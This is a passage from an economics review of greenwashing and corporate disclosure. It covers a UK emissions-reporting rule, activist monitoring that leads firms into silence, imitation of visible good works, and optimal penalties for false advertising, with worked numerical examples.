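The model predicts that claims will become more modest when more firms can measure their performance. De Bettignies and colleagues test this prediction using a British rule that came into force in October 2013. *The Companies Act 2006 (Strategic Report and Directors' Report) Regulations 2013* require quoted companies to report how many tonnes of greenhouse gases they emit by burning fuel, running facilities and using purchased energy. The duty applies only where it is "practical for the company to obtain the information". A company that leaves something out must state what is missing and why.

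Earlier researchers treated the rule as compulsory disclosure and mostly studied its effect on emissions and company value. De Bettignies and colleagues noticed an exception in it. On their reading, companies must try to measure their emissions but can withhold an embarrassing figure by saying they could not obtain it. The rule would then raise γ and leave disclosure voluntary, as in the model.

It is unclear how many companies used the exception. De Bettignies and colleagues say that by 2020 only 75% of the 150 largest companies on the London Stock Exchange clearly disclosed their emissions. They cite a review by the environmental law charity ClientEarth, but ClientEarth's *Accountability Emergency* (2021) covers 250 companies, the hundred largest and the next 150. Turner, in *Majority of FSTE 250 firms ignore climate-related factors in annual reports*, reports from the same review that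 15% of companies failed to disclose their emissions, while the news site edie reports 5%. These figures would be consistent if the 75% described only the smaller 150, nearly all of the top hundred disclosed clearly, and some companies disclosed only vaguely. In that case, few large companies withheld their figures, and the rule worked much like compulsory disclosure for them. The model can represent compulsory disclosure by setting γ to 1, but the test would then provide less evidence about voluntary disclosure.

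De Bettignies and colleagues measure companies' environmental claims with a 0-to-100 score from the data company Refinitiv. The score draws on what companies say in reports, on websites and in stock exchange filings, so a high score means that a company reports a lot of environmental activity, whether or not the activity is real. The researchers compare British companies with companies in 15 other European countries between 2005 and 2015 to see whether scores changed differently in Britain.

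In the simplest comparison, the average score rose by about 8 points in Britain and about 13 elsewhere. The difference stays close to 5 points after adjusting for company size, profitability, industry and country. It shrinks to 3.2 points when each company is compared only with its own past, which is still more than chance would easily explain. Scores in the two groups had moved in parallel before 2011. When de Bettignies and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the rule had started in 2007 or 2008, they found no clear effect.

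Several details make the result less secure. The study, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, dates the change from 2011, when the British government published its assessment of the policy. According to Resource Media's *Regulations laid for emissions reporting* (2013), ministers first announced the rule in June 2012, and it applied to financial years ending on or after 30 September 2013. British scores had already started to fall behind in 2011. Companies may have begun to prepare early, but buyers had little reason to expect figures from them before the rule existed. The result holds with a start date of 2012 and with both 2011 and 2012 left out, so it does not depend on the exact year. Something else that happened in Britain around that time could still explain it.

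The evidence is also weak for the companies that should have reacted most. Many European companies already had to report emissions under the EU's carbon trading scheme, so the British rule should have mattered more to those outside it. When each company outside the scheme is compared with its own past, the estimated effect is 2.4 points, which is smaller than the 3.2 for the whole sample and no longer distinguishable from zero. This group is about half the size of the whole sample, so the estimate is imprecise, but it gives no sign of the larger effect the theory implies.

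Refinitiv's score has three parts, and the one on emissions reduction barely moved in the same comparison (0.9 points). De Bettignies and colleagues suggest that firms exaggerate less about emissions in the first place because outsiders can check such claims more easily. Alternatively, companies may have earned points in this category by publishing the figures that the rule required, which would hide any fall in exaggeration.

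### Companies that had and had not reported before

If the model is right, the rule should have restrained only the bad firms. Nobody can observe which firms are good or bad, so de Bettignies and colleagues use past openness as a proxy. The Carbon Disclosure Project, a charity, asks companies each year for their emissions, and companies may answer publicly, answer privately or decline. British companies that answered publicly in at least three of the four years from 2010 to 2013 count as good, and the rest count as bad.

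The frequent reporters had a median score of 54 and the others a median of 27, as the model predicts. After 2011, the frequent reporters' scores rose 3.5 to 6.3 points more than the others' scores, depending on the method. The lowest estimate is only weakly significant.

This comparison tests the mechanism more directly because it focuses on firms that should have had something to hide. But three of the four years used to classify companies fall after the study's start date. A company that lost interest in environmental reporting in 2011, for whatever reason, would be less likely to answer the charity publicly and would also tend to have a lower score. It would count as a bad firm that had stopped exaggerating. Classifying firms using only years before the study began would avoid this problem.

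### Fewer claims and truer claims

The study measures how much companies claim but has no independent measure of how much of that is true. In the model, fewer claims mean fewer lies, because good firms always claim to be good and any claim that disappears must have been false. Outside the model, good firms may also stop making claims, as in Lyon and Maxwell's theory that activists can frighten firms into silence. Suppose that 100 firms all claim to be good, half of them truthfully, and that 30 then stop. The share of true claims rises from 50% to 71% if those 30 were lying, but falls to 29% if they were good firms. Refinitiv's score might look the same in both cases.

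The comparison within Britain counts somewhat against the second explanation, because the companies that fell behind were those that had seldom published their emissions. But some of them may have had respectable emissions and no way to measure them. The slower rise in the score could also mean that British companies did less for the environment than companies elsewhere and reported their efforts accurately.

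Refinitiv's score ranks companies against one another, so British companies' scores could fall even if their own reporting stayed the same, provided companies elsewhere began to report more. France and Norway introduced reporting requirements around 2012. De Bettignies and colleagues excluded these two countries, along with Ireland and Switzerland, and still found an effect of about 4 to 5 points, so those laws are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

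A more direct test would compare what each company claimed with what it emitted, before and after the rule. Researchers made a similar comparison for the American utilities in the voluntary register, whose emissions they could calculate from fuel records. Until someone does the same for the British companies, the evidence supports the prediction that claims become more modest as measurement spreads, but only suggests that they become more truthful.

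### Measurement before punishment

De Bettignies and colleagues conclude that governments may not need to force firms to disclose their performance. It may be enough, and cheaper, to make sure that firms can measure it and let buyers draw their own conclusions when firms don't disclose it.

In the model, doing this before punishing unsupported claims also spares good firms. Suppose a regulator fines every firm that claims to be good without publishing figures. With γ at 0.2, the fine would hit 40 good firms along with the 50 bad ones. With γ at 0.9, it would hit only 5 good firms, and most of the bad firms would have stopped lying before the regulator acted.

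The European Union has gone about it in the opposite order. Gros (2026) reports in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing* that it planned a two-part system, but only half survived. From 27 September 2026 companies may not sell products with unfounded claims such as "eco-friendly" or "climate neutral", but they have no clear way of proving that such a claim is true. This may do little harm when the claim is as vague as "eco-friendly", but a company that has really cut its emissions may have to keep quiet about an achievement that buyers would have paid for.

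In the example, raising γ from 0.2 to 0.4 lets more good firms prove their quality, but every bad firm still lies. A regulator expanding measurement therefore needs patience, because the programme could look like a failure at the halfway point, just before it began to work.

Others would require disclosure from the start. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silent Greenwashing* (2024) argues that this would fix the market by removing the difference between what firms and buyers know. It points out that buyers' concern for the environment has strongly affected the development of electric cars, where anyone can see what kind of engine they are buying. In the model, too, compulsory disclosure works better than measurement alone, because it ends lying completely, whereas a fifth of bad firms still lie when γ is 0.9. The argument for measurement alone is that disclosure requirements are expensive to enforce.

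A requirement to measure also needs enforcing, and a regulator can't easily tell whether a company that claims measurement is impractical has really tried. This matters less in the model than one might expect, because only the good firms' figures put pressure on the bad ones, and good firms want to have them. Once γ is above the threshold, a good firm gets 10 with a figure and 6 without one, so it would pay up to 4 for a measurement even without a legal requirement. If measuring costs more than 4, or if nobody has agreed how to do it, a subsidy or a common method might achieve as much as a legal duty.

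## The view that monitoring makes firms say less

A monitor that examines only what firms publish cannot fault a firm that publishes nothing. Lyon and Maxwell modelled how firms respond to activists after noticing that activists attacked BP's green advertising more than Exxon's open scepticism. They conclude that more pressure from activists always reduces selective disclosure, but does not always make firms more open. Firms with poor prospects start to publish their bad news along with the good, while firms with better prospects may stop publishing their good news.

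In this view, the firms that fall silent had been making true but incomplete claims, unlike those in the deterrence models, where silence was a good result because the firms had been lying.

### A firm that can withhold but cannot lie

In the model, a single publicly traded firm runs two activities that might harm the environment, such as two factories. Each activity succeeds with probability r. A success adds u to the firm's value, and a failure adds a smaller amount, d. Investors know r but not the outcomes. The manager learns each outcome early with probability θ and then decides what to publish. He wants the highest possible share price, perhaps because his bonus depends on it. Later, everybody learns both outcomes.

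The probability θ resembles signal availability (γ) in the model of de Bettignies and colleagues, except that the manager may know about one factory and not the other. This gives him an excuse for reporting on only one, because the firm may really have no information about the other.

In this model, outsiders can verify whatever the manager publishes, so he can leave out failures but not make up successes. The model therefore does not cover a cannery that falsely promises to spare dolphins, but it fits Royal Caribbean's selective advertising of its wastewater treatment well.

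An activist investigates every firm that reports a success without reporting both outcomes. If the firm is hiding a known failure, the activist proves it with probability q and imposes a penalty L, for example by organising a boycott. (Lyon and Maxwell write these as α and P.) The firm keeps the higher share price that it gained by hiding the failure, so its expected loss is qL. The activist punishes only concealment, so she has to investigate early, because the final outcomes show which activities failed but not what the manager knew when he reported.

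The key quantity compares the expected penalty with the most that hiding a failure could gain:

η = qL/(u − d).

The denominator is the difference between an activity that investors know succeeded and one they know failed. When η is 0, hiding a failure costs the firm nothing. Once η reaches 1, the firm can no longer gain by hiding a failure while reporting a success.

### Three responses to a mixed record

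Most managers have an easy decision. Those who know only of successes report them, and those who know only of failures say nothing, since they have no good news and the activist does not punish silence. A manager who knows that one activity succeeded and the other failed has a more difficult decision.

He can disclose both outcomes, in which case investors value the two activities at u + d. He can disclose only the good outcome, which is selective disclosure. Investors then suspect that he is hiding a failure, but they recognize that he may not know the other outcome, so they pay more than u + d. He also risks the penalty. Or he can say nothing, which avoids the penalty but makes the firm look the same as firms with only bad news or no news.

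Suppose that u = 1, d = 0 and θ = 0.5, so that η equals qL. A weak firm's activities succeed 30% of the time and a strong firm's 80%. The table shows what each response earns a firm with one known success and one known failure, minus the expected penalty.

| | Weak firm, qL = 0.1 | Strong firm, qL = 0.1 | Weak firm, qL = 0.6 | Strong firm, qL = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell all | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
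| Tell the good half | 1.18 − 0.10 = 1.08 | 1.67 − 0.10 = 1.57 | 1.30 − 0.60 = 0.70 | 1.80 − 0.60 = 1.20 |
| Say nothing | 0.35 | 1.33 | 0.35 | 1.27 |
| Best response | Tell the good half | Tell the good half | Tell all | Say nothing |

Investors price shares by what they can infer from a firm's report. Of 100 strong firms, 16 report two successes. Another 40 know of one success and nothing about the other activity. They are worth 1.8 on average, because the other activity succeeds 80% of the time. Another 8 know of one success and one failure and are worth 1. If those 8 report only the success, investors cannot tell them from the 40 and pay the average of all 48, which is 1.67. The remaining 36 have no success to report. Of these, 25 know nothing and are worth 1.6 on average, 10 know of one failure and are worth 0.8 on average, and 1 knows of two failures and is worth nothing. Investors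 pay the average of these 36, 1.33, for a firm that reports nothing.

At the higher penalty, investors no longer expect a firm that reports one success to be hiding failures, so they pay 1.80 for a strong firm that reports one. A strong firm with a mixed record could report only its success, but it would keep only 1.20 after the expected penalty. If all 8 such firms stay silent, the average silent firm is worth 1.27, so silence is slightly better. A weak firm does best by reporting its full record, because investors pay only 0.35 for a weak firm that stays silent.

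Each firm's behaviour changes gradually between the two penalties. The weak firm reports only its success until qL reaches 0.18, and always reports both its success and its failure from 0.30 onwards. In between, it hides its failure some of the time, for example 71% of the time at 0.20. The strong firm reports only its success until 0.33 and always stays silent from 0.53. An activist who wanted these two firms to publish as many outcomes as possible would therefore stop increasing the pressure at about 0.30, when the weak firm reports both outcomes and the strong firm still reports its success.

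### Where silence begins

Once the penalty stops a firm with one success and one failure from reporting only the success, the firm chooses between reporting both and saying nothing. If it reports both, investors know that only one activity succeeded. Silence is therefore better for the firm if investors think a silent firm's activities are more likely than not to have succeeded.

Suppose, to begin with, that only firms without a known success are silent. An activity's success goes unreported when the manager does not know about it, which happens with probability r(1 − θ). The probability that the manager has no success to report for that activity, for whatever reason, is 1 − rθ. Investors therefore estimate the chance of success at

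r(1 − θ)/(1 − rθ).

Setting this equal to one half gives the cutoff

r = 1/(2 − θ),

which is 0.67 when θ is 0.5. Firms below the cutoff tell all and firms above it stay silent. When firms with mixed records join the silent group, they pull its average towards one success in two but cannot pull it past that point, so the cutoff does not move. It also does not depend on u or d.

Once η reaches 1, the cutoff applies for every value of θ. Below that, some firms may still find it worthwhile to tell the good half some of the time. In the example, all firms stop doing so at an η of 0.67.

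The firms with the better expected record say less because investors already think well of them. When a strong firm reports a success, its price rises only a little because investors expected it, but when it admits a failure, its price falls a lot. Investors expect less of a weak firm, so its price rises more after a success and falls less after a failure.

Strong firms still report successes when they know of no failure. When the expected penalty rises from 0.1 to 0.6, a strong firm's average number of published outcomes falls only from 0.80 to 0.72, while a weak firm's rises from 0.30 to 0.41. Near the cutoff, though, a better firm may publish less than a worse one. When η is 1, a firm with r = 0.6 publishes 0.72 outcomes on average, while a firm with r = 0.7 publishes 0.60.

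Lyon and Maxwell use this to explain why some studies found that dirtier firms disclose more, while others found that cleaner firms do. A theory that fits both findings is hard to refute, so they recommend that researchers also measure how much pressure each firm faces from activists.

Some of the evidence Lyon and Maxwell cite supports the prediction that pressure makes some firms disclose more, but it does not test whether others fall silent. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, major oil companies on average doubled the space given to environmental matters in their annual reports. Lyon and Maxwell attribute this to closer scrutiny. But the spill also led the public and shareholders to reconsider how risky the whole industry was. In the model, this corresponds to a fall in r, which makes full disclosure more attractive even if scrutiny stays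 the same. The episode therefore does not show how much of the increase came from scrutiny.

### Fewer statements and better prices

Lyon and Maxwell regard the silence of strong firms as a loss of public information. The worked example gives some reason to doubt this, because the share prices of its 100 strong firms are more accurate when firms publish less. Accuracy here is the average gap between a firm's share price and what investors would pay if they knew everything the manager knew. The gap is 0.24 when firms with mixed records disclose only the good half, and 0.16 when they stay silent.

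The gap falls because a reported success becomes more reliable. The 40 strong firms that really know of only one success are worth 1.8, but investors pay 1.67 for them when other firms are hiding failures. Once the firms hiding failures go silent instead, investors pay 1.8 for the 40. Firms with mixed records are still overpriced, but by 0.27 instead of 0.67. Their silence is still worse than full disclosure, which would cut the average gap to 0.13. It also hurts firms with no information, whose price falls from 1.33 to 1.27 although they are worth 1.6.

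Counting how often firms speak is therefore a poor way to judge whether a monitor has helped, even in a model that predicts silence.

### Better internal information

An environmental management system is a set of procedures for measuring and managing a firm's effects on the environment. ISO 14001 is the best-known standard for these systems. In the model, investors know that such a system raises θ, the probability that the manager knows how an activity turned out.

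Investors are more suspicious of silence when θ is higher. If θ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, few silent strong firms can still be unaware of their own performance, and investors pay 0.57 for a silent firm instead of 1.33. The cutoff rises from 0.67 to 0.91, so the strong firm with a mixed record no longer stays silent. At an expected penalty of 0.6, it discloses its full record 81% of the time and only the good half the rest of the time. It switches from silence to disclosure once θ exceeds 0.75.

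Information also makes a weak activist more effective. With an expected penalty of 0.1 and a θ of 0.5, the weak firm always hides its failure. With the same penalty and a θ of 0.9, it discloses its full record about two-thirds of the time. As θ approaches 1, every firm with a mixed record discloses all of it, as in the unravelling argument, as long as there is some penalty for disclosing only the good half.

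In this model, the firm has no reason to install such a system, because its share price before the outcomes are known, 2[ru + (1 − r)d], does not depend on θ. A manager who has learned of a failure would prefer not to have the system, because it makes ignorance harder to claim. In the model of de Bettignies and colleagues, by contrast, good firms know they are good and will pay for a measurement that proves it. Lyon and Maxwell cite Delmas, who found that many American firms declined to adopt ISO 14001 because they wanted to limit public access to internal information.

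Lyon and Maxwell therefore see a case for public programmes that encourage firms to adopt these management systems. Many such programmes already existed in the United States, but they were based on the hope that a management system makes a firm cleaner, which researchers had not established. Lyon and Maxwell rely only on the weaker assumption that managers learn more from the system. Their argument would still fail if investors did not know about the system or if managers could avoid recording bad results.

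### An activist with her own aims

Lyon and Maxwell have the activist in their model follow a fixed rule because economists have no accepted theory of what activists want. Activists might want members, donations or a change in the industry.

An activist who can choose how often to investigate might not keep investigating at the same rate. At an expected penalty of 0.6, the weak firm discloses everything and the strong firm with a mixed record says nothing, so every firm the activist investigates turns out to be honest and to have known of only one success. If investigations are expensive, or donors want to see results, the activist will probably do fewer of them, and some firms will go back to hiding failures. The monitor faces the same problem in the inspection game.

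Lyon and Maxwell advise activists who want more disclosure to concentrate on firms that probably have poor records and know a lot about their own performance. An activist who wants publicity may instead prefer an admired brand, because exposing it makes a better story, but that kind of firm is more likely to respond by saying less.

The rule also assumes that the activist never makes a mistake. With false alarms, a firm that honestly reports its only known success might fall silent too. In the example, this happens only if the activist is very inaccurate or the penalty is very heavy. An honest strong firm gets 1.80 by reporting and 1.27 by staying silent, so it keeps reporting until the expected penalty from false alarms exceeds 0.53. To reach that level, the activist would have to punish honest firms almost 90% as often as guilty ones when qL is 0.6, but only 18% as often when qL is 3.

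### A firm that could improve

Lyon and Maxwell's model fixes the probability of success, so the activist can change what the firm says but not what it does. They leave the choice of projects to later research. They note that some firms have been accused of favouring projects that are very likely to succeed but do little good, which their model cannot represent because its two activities are identical. Cartellier and colleagues let companies choose how much to cut emissions, and in their model, penalising companies caught exaggerating shifts effort from communication to cutting emissions.

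Heavier monitoring can strengthen a manager's incentive to improve his firm even when it leads him to say less. Suppose the manager of the strong firm could secretly spend money to make one activity more likely to succeed. When the expected penalty rises from 0.1 to 0.6, the average value to him of learning of a success instead of a failure, after any penalty, rises from 0.36 to 0.55, although he now says nothing if his record is mixed. For the weak firm, the value rises from 0.80 to 0.85. A success is worth more under heavier monitoring because investors trust reports of it more. This is only a rough extension of the model, since investors who knew about the spending would also expect more successes.

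### If silence were also costly

The activist's rule leaves most concealment unpunished. Of 100 weak firms, about 10 have a mixed record, while 47 know of at least one failure, have no success to report and say nothing. The activist punishes a firm that reports its successes and hides its failures, but she never investigates the 47 that say nothing.

Investors in the model already distrust silence to some extent. They value a strong firm at 1.60 before anyone reports, but pay only 1.33 if it then stays silent. If they instead assumed that a silent firm had failed at everything, a firm with a mixed record would always report something, because telling all earns 1 and silence would earn 0. But at an expected penalty of 0.6, the strong firm would go back to selective disclosure, because reporting only the good half of its record would earn 1.67 − 0.60 = 1.07. It would always tell all only once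 the expected penalty reached 0.80. An activist who also punished silent firms for hiding failures, with the same expected penalty, would get the same result, because silence would then earn the strong firm about 0.73.

Buyers' distrust therefore stops good firms from going quiet, but a moderate penalty may then bring back the half-truths the activist set out to stop. Such distrust is also unfair when managers often lack information. With θ at 0.5, a quarter of firms know nothing about either activity, and investors who assumed the worst would treat them all as failures. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2024) make a similar point about lawsuits over undisclosed company news. A share price can drift down while a firm is silent even if its managers had nothing to disclose, so a court that blames the whole fall on concealment encourages excessive litigation and distorts what firms disclose.

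Penalizing firms for withholding information can make them disclose less. Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, studies a seller who must pay damages to buyers, in proportion to how much they overpaid, if an investigator finds that he withheld an estimate of an asset's value. Over a wide range of conditions, the seller discloses less often as damages rise. The published version, *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (2017), reports that he also discloses less often when detection becomes more likely.

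Expected damages lead sellers to disclose less because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller has said nothing. Suppose that assets are worth anything from 0 to 10 with equal probability, and that half of sellers know their asset's value. Without damages, buyers pay a silent seller 4.14, so every informed seller whose asset is worth less than that stays silent. If expected damages are half of the overpayment, buyers pay 4.49, so more sellers stay silent. Damages reduce what a seller gains by withholding but never turn the gain into a loss, so they do not offset the effect of the higher price. A boycott does not compensate buyers, so Dye's result probably does not apply to activists.

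The remaining possibility is to require disclosure. In a 2006 working paper, Lyon and Maxwell found that a legal duty to disclose could work better than activists' audits, but that the necessary penalties might be too large for politicians to accept. In the example, a strong firm that knows of two failures is worth nothing if it discloses them. If every other firm obeyed the law, only firms without information would be silent, and investors would pay 1.60 for a silent firm. The expected penalty for hiding the failures would therefore have to be at least 1.60. If the regulator caught one offender in ten, the fine would have to be 16, or ten times what investors expect a strong firm's two activities to be worth. Lyon and Maxwell suggest that making firms disclose everything may take a combination of disclosure rules, activists' audits and management systems.

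## The view that some overstatement should be tolerated

A firm that wants undeserved credit often has to do some good to get it, such as planting trees or fitting a few ships with better wastewater treatment, even if it neglects everything outsiders cannot see. A monitor that stops the firm from overstating its record may also end these efforts. Economists who study false advertising have a separate reason to tolerate some of it. Buyers who doubt firms' claims will not pay high prices, so some lying can leave them better off.

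### Imitators who do real good works

Wu and colleagues study selective investment by a profit-driven firm and a responsible one, which also spends money on good works that nobody will notice. Buyers prefer the responsible firm but see only some of what each firm does. If they see little, the profit-driven firm copies the responsible firm's visible works and skips the hidden ones. Buyers can then no longer make an informed choice, but total spending on good works rises.

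A simple example, with numbers that do not come from the paper, shows how this can happen. There are two responsible firms and one profit-driven firm. Each responsible firm has 12 to spend and prefers to put 6 into visible works and 6 into hidden ones. Buyers pay a premium of 12 to a firm they are sure is responsible. If all three firms spend 6 on visible works, buyers know only that two in three are responsible, so they pay each firm a premium of 8. The profit-driven firm therefore gains 2 by imitating the responsible firms, since it spends 6 and earns 8.

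The responsible firms can stop this only by making their visible works too expensive to copy. An imitator that fooled buyers completely would earn 12, so each responsible firm has to spend its whole budget of 12 on visible works.

| Spending by all three firms | Works visible at the start | Works hidden at the start | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible firms tolerate the imitator | 18 | 12 | 30 |
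| Responsible firms shut the imitator out | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Buyers can see everything | 12 | 12 | 24 |

Shutting the imitator out reduces total spending by 6 and eliminates the hidden works. It also raises each responsible firm's premium from 8 to 12, so a responsible firm will shut the imitator out unless it values its hidden works at more than 4.

Total spending falls here only because the responsible firms have to take money for visible works from their hidden ones. If each had another 6 that it would otherwise keep as profit, it could spend 12 on visible works and still spend 6 on hidden ones, bringing total spending to 36. The threat of imitation would then produce more good works than actual imitation would.

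### What buyers can see

In this model, transparency is how much buyers see of what firms do. Wu and colleagues find that enough transparency ends the imitation but can lead the responsible firm to spend extra on visible works to keep imitators away. This extra spending shrinks as transparency increases further.

The illustration shows the same pattern if the responsible firm spreads its 12 evenly over twelve activities. When buyers see six of them, the firm has to move 6 from hidden to visible activities to shut the imitator out. When buyers see nine, it has to move only 3, but the three hidden activities then get nothing. When buyers see all twelve, an imitator would have to spend 12 to earn 12, so the responsible firm can spend its money as it likes. A monitor that exposes a few more activities may therefore cause some neglect that a more thorough monitor would avoid.

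Wu and colleagues also find that bigger budgets can make the social outcome worse. In their illustration, each of the two responsible firms has a budget of 10 and cannot afford to shut the imitator out, so it spends 5 on visible works and 5 on hidden ones. The imitator copies the visible 5, and the three firms together spend 25, of which 10 is hidden. If each responsible firm gets another 2, it can shut the imitator out, but total spending drops to 24 and none of it goes to hidden works.

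More bargaining power for consumers can have a similar effect. If they force the premium down from 12 to 6, the profit-driven firm can no longer gain by spending 6 on imitation, so it stops doing good works.

### Copying works and copying words

The case for tolerating overstatement is much weaker if the imitator can succeed with claims alone. *Greenwashing Under Competition* distinguishes action-based greenwashing, in which a profit-driven firm invests in visible good works, from message-based greenwashing, in which it advertises its responsibility.

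Suppose an advertisement costing 1 impresses buyers as much as visible works costing 6. The profit-driven firm in the illustration then buys the advertisement, and total spending on good works is 24 instead of 30. The responsible firms still earn only 8 each. If they needed a premium of at least 9 to keep investing, they would stop, and there would be no good works.

Chen (2023) finds a similar effect among investors who care about the environment. When managers can easily manipulate their disclosures, a stronger preference for green firms can reduce green investment. Managers greenwash more, which makes disclosures less reliable, so investors pay less for a green claim.

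*Greenwashing Under Competition* finds that more influential advertising can increase both good works and social welfare when buyers can see much of what firms do. When buyers see little, greenwashing persists if competition is weak, but if competition is intense, the responsible firm spends more on visible works to prevent it. Consumers lose from greenwashing even where society as a whole gains, so the people harmed by the deception may not be the ones who benefit from the good works.

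A monitor persuaded by this argument would pursue false statements, which are also the easiest to prove, and leave visible good works alone.

### Lower prices from two competing sellers

The argument about prices does not assume that a firm making false claims also does some good. Piccolo, Tedeschi and Ursino (2015), in *How Limiting Deceptive Practices Harms Consumers*, model two sellers, one of which has a better product. The buyer knows this but cannot tell which seller it is. Production costs nothing, and a seller who makes a sale with a false claim expects to pay a fine.

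Suppose the better product is worth 10 to the buyer and the worse one 6. If the fine is at least 4, the low-quality seller gains nothing by claiming to sell the better product. The low-quality seller's price falls to zero, and the high-quality seller can charge 4, the difference in value. The buyer pays 4 for a product worth 10 and is 6 better off.

With no fine, both sellers claim high quality. The buyer expects a value of 8 from either, so the sellers can compete only on price, which falls to zero. Half the time the buyer gets the worse product, but he is 8 better off on average.

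A moderate fine is worse for the buyer than either extreme. With a fine of 3, the low-quality seller still lies but cannot charge less than 3 without losing money, so the price settles at 3 and the buyer is only 5 better off. *Regulating Product Communication* similarly finds that low fines for false claims are always worse than none, and that high fines improve welfare only if truthful disclosure is fairly cheap.

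Without a fine, the buyer gains 2 at the expense of the honest seller, who loses 4. The other 2 is wasted because the buyer ends up with the worse product half the time. Piccolo and colleagues also take each seller's quality as given. If the better product cost 4 to make, the honest seller could not recover that cost at a price of zero and would stop making it. The result therefore applies poorly to a market where the main question is whether firms will invest in quality.

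The case for tolerating some overstatement also requires the two products to be fairly similar. If the worse one is worth less than half the difference between them, the regulator needs a price cap as well. The sellers must also compete, because if they keep the price as high as buyers will accept, tolerating false claims has no advantage in this version of the model.

For a single seller whose product may be good or bad, Piccolo and colleagues find that the best fine is half the difference in value, or 2 in the example. With a lower fine, the seller charges 8 for either product, and the buyer gains nothing on average. With a fine of 4 or more, the seller proves its quality and charges the product's full value, 10 or 6. With a fine of 2, a good seller can charge only 8, because a bad seller would imitate it at any higher price. The buyer then gains 2 when the product is good, which is half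 the time.

### A monopolist whose claims are only partly credible

Piccolo and colleagues conclude that buyers benefit from lies only when sellers compete. Rhodes and Wilson disagree in *False Advertising* (2017). In their model, buyers differ in how much they like the product, so even a monopolist cannot always charge each buyer the full value. Some bad firms lie and others tell the truth, so a claim is informative but not certain to be true.

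Lying then persuades some buyers to pay too much for a bad product. It also makes all claims less credible, so good firms have to lower their prices.

In one of their examples, with values multiplied by ten here, a bad product is worth between 0 and 10, depending on the buyer, and a good one between 15 and 25. Half of firms sell good products. The table shows average gains per potential buyer, calculated from the model.

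| Bad firms that lie | Price with a quality claim | Gain from a good firm | Gain from a liar | Gain over all firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 5 | – | 3.1 |
| Half | 10 | 10 | −5 | 4.1 |
| All | 8.75 | 10.4 | −2.7 | 3.8 |

Buyers do best when half of the bad firms lie, which happens at a penalty of 7.5. Their average gain is then 30% higher than when no firm lies and about 6% higher than when every bad firm lies. No firm lies if the penalty is 12.5 or more, and every bad firm lies if it is below about 5.2.

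The best penalty depends on the products. If the difference in value between a good and a bad product were less than 10 for each buyer, the regulator should end lying altogether. Rhodes and Wilson also make an exception for many markets in which bad products are dangerous. If a bad product in the example were harmful enough to be worth between −50 and −40, the best penalty would still let some bad firms lie, but only one in twelve.

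Rhodes and Wilson apply the argument to the manufacturer of Nurofen, which sold four effectively identical painkillers in Australia for specific kinds of pain, at twice the price of its ordinary product. The strategy brought in an estimated 45 million Australian dollars, and the manufacturer was fined 6 million. Rhodes and Wilson suggest that such a moderate fine may have been right, depending on the details, because nobody was physically harmed. But their argument relies on buyers being sceptical enough to force prices down, and people who paid double for the same pill do not seem to have been very sceptical.

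Unlike Piccolo and colleagues, Rhodes and Wilson also let the firm choose its quality. A zero penalty is then never best for buyers, because a good firm earns no more than a bad one and no firm invests. For positive penalties up to the level that ends all lying, a firm invests if quality costs no more than the penalty. In the example, lowering the penalty from 12.5 to 7.5 would stop every firm whose cost lies between those two figures from investing. Tolerating some lies can still be best for buyers, but only if few firms have costs near the top of that range.

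### Claims that run ahead of testing

A firm may not know whether its claim is true. Corts (2014), in *Finite Optimal Penalties for False Advertising*, considers firms that know how likely their product is to be good but must pay to find out for certain. The regulator can punish a claim only if the product turns out to be bad. Corts shows that society may do better if firms with promising products make "speculative claims" without testing, so the best penalty is limited and some claims will be false.

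Suppose a good product is worth 10, a bad one is worth nothing, and a conclusive test costs 4. An optimistic firm has a 90% chance of having a good product and a pessimistic firm a 30% chance. If only optimistic firms make the claim, buyers pay 9 for the product. With a penalty of 20, the optimistic firm expects to lose 2 in penalties and the pessimistic firm 14, so only the optimistic firm makes the claim, and buyers learn something from its willingness to take the risk.

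If the penalty rises above about 50, the optimistic firm tests its product before making a claim. The test costs 4 and removes a one-in-ten chance of making a false claim, so the firm spends 40 for every false claim it avoids. That is a poor use of money if a bad product is merely worthless, but it may be worthwhile if a bad product can injure someone.

Buyers who know that one claim in ten is false and pay accordingly do not believe that quality is higher than the firm knows it to be. Corts would therefore tolerate some false claims, but not overstatement in the strict sense. In an earlier paper, Corts (2013) finds that requiring firms to have evidence before they make a claim often informs buyers better and does more for welfare than a ban on false claims alone.

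### Harm to people outside the sale

In the false-advertising models, a bad product hurts only the person who buys it. Pollution and unsafe working conditions mostly hurt other people, and a lower price doesn't compensate them. It may even hurt them more, if it leads people to buy more from the firms responsible.

Selective investment raises the same problem. In the three-firm illustration, tolerating the imitator adds 6 in visible works but also brings it more customers. A passenger attracted by Royal Caribbean's advertising of its wastewater treatment could easily have sailed on one of the many ships that lacked it. If the imitator's extra sales cause more than 6 in hidden harm, its visible works do not make up for that harm.

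It also matters which buyers the firm deceives. In Rhodes and Wilson's example, when half of the bad firms lie, good firms' customers gain an extra 5 each, while the liars' customers lose 5. Averaging these gains and losses is fair if all buyers are equally likely to meet a liar, but not if the same poorly informed buyers meet liars repeatedly. Rhodes and Wilson note that in models where buyers believe every claim, false advertising raises profits and makes consumers worse off, although total welfare may rise because firms sell more.

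Lies may also be most common where buyers are least suspicious. Ursino, Piccolo and Tedeschi argue in *Deceptive Advertising with Rational Buyers* that sellers invest more in deceptive advertising when they have a better reputation.

### Trust that honest firms lose

Imitation cuts the responsible firms' premium in the illustration by a third, from 12 to 8, assuming buyers know exactly how many firms are imitators. After a scandal, buyers may become more suspicious than the facts justify. If they came to believe that only one firm in four was responsible, the premium would fall to 3, and the profit-driven firm would no longer spend 6 to earn it. The extra good works would then disappear, and the responsible firms would still be distrusted.

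Delmas and Burbano (2011), in *The Drivers of Greenwashing*, warn that greenwashing can damage confidence in environmentally friendly firms and products generally. *Why do firms choose to greenwash* describes two opposing effects on other firms. When greenwashing is exposed often, the public loses trust in the industry, which brings more scrutiny and makes discovery more likely. But greenwashing cuts costs, so firms that get away with it encourage their competitors to copy them.

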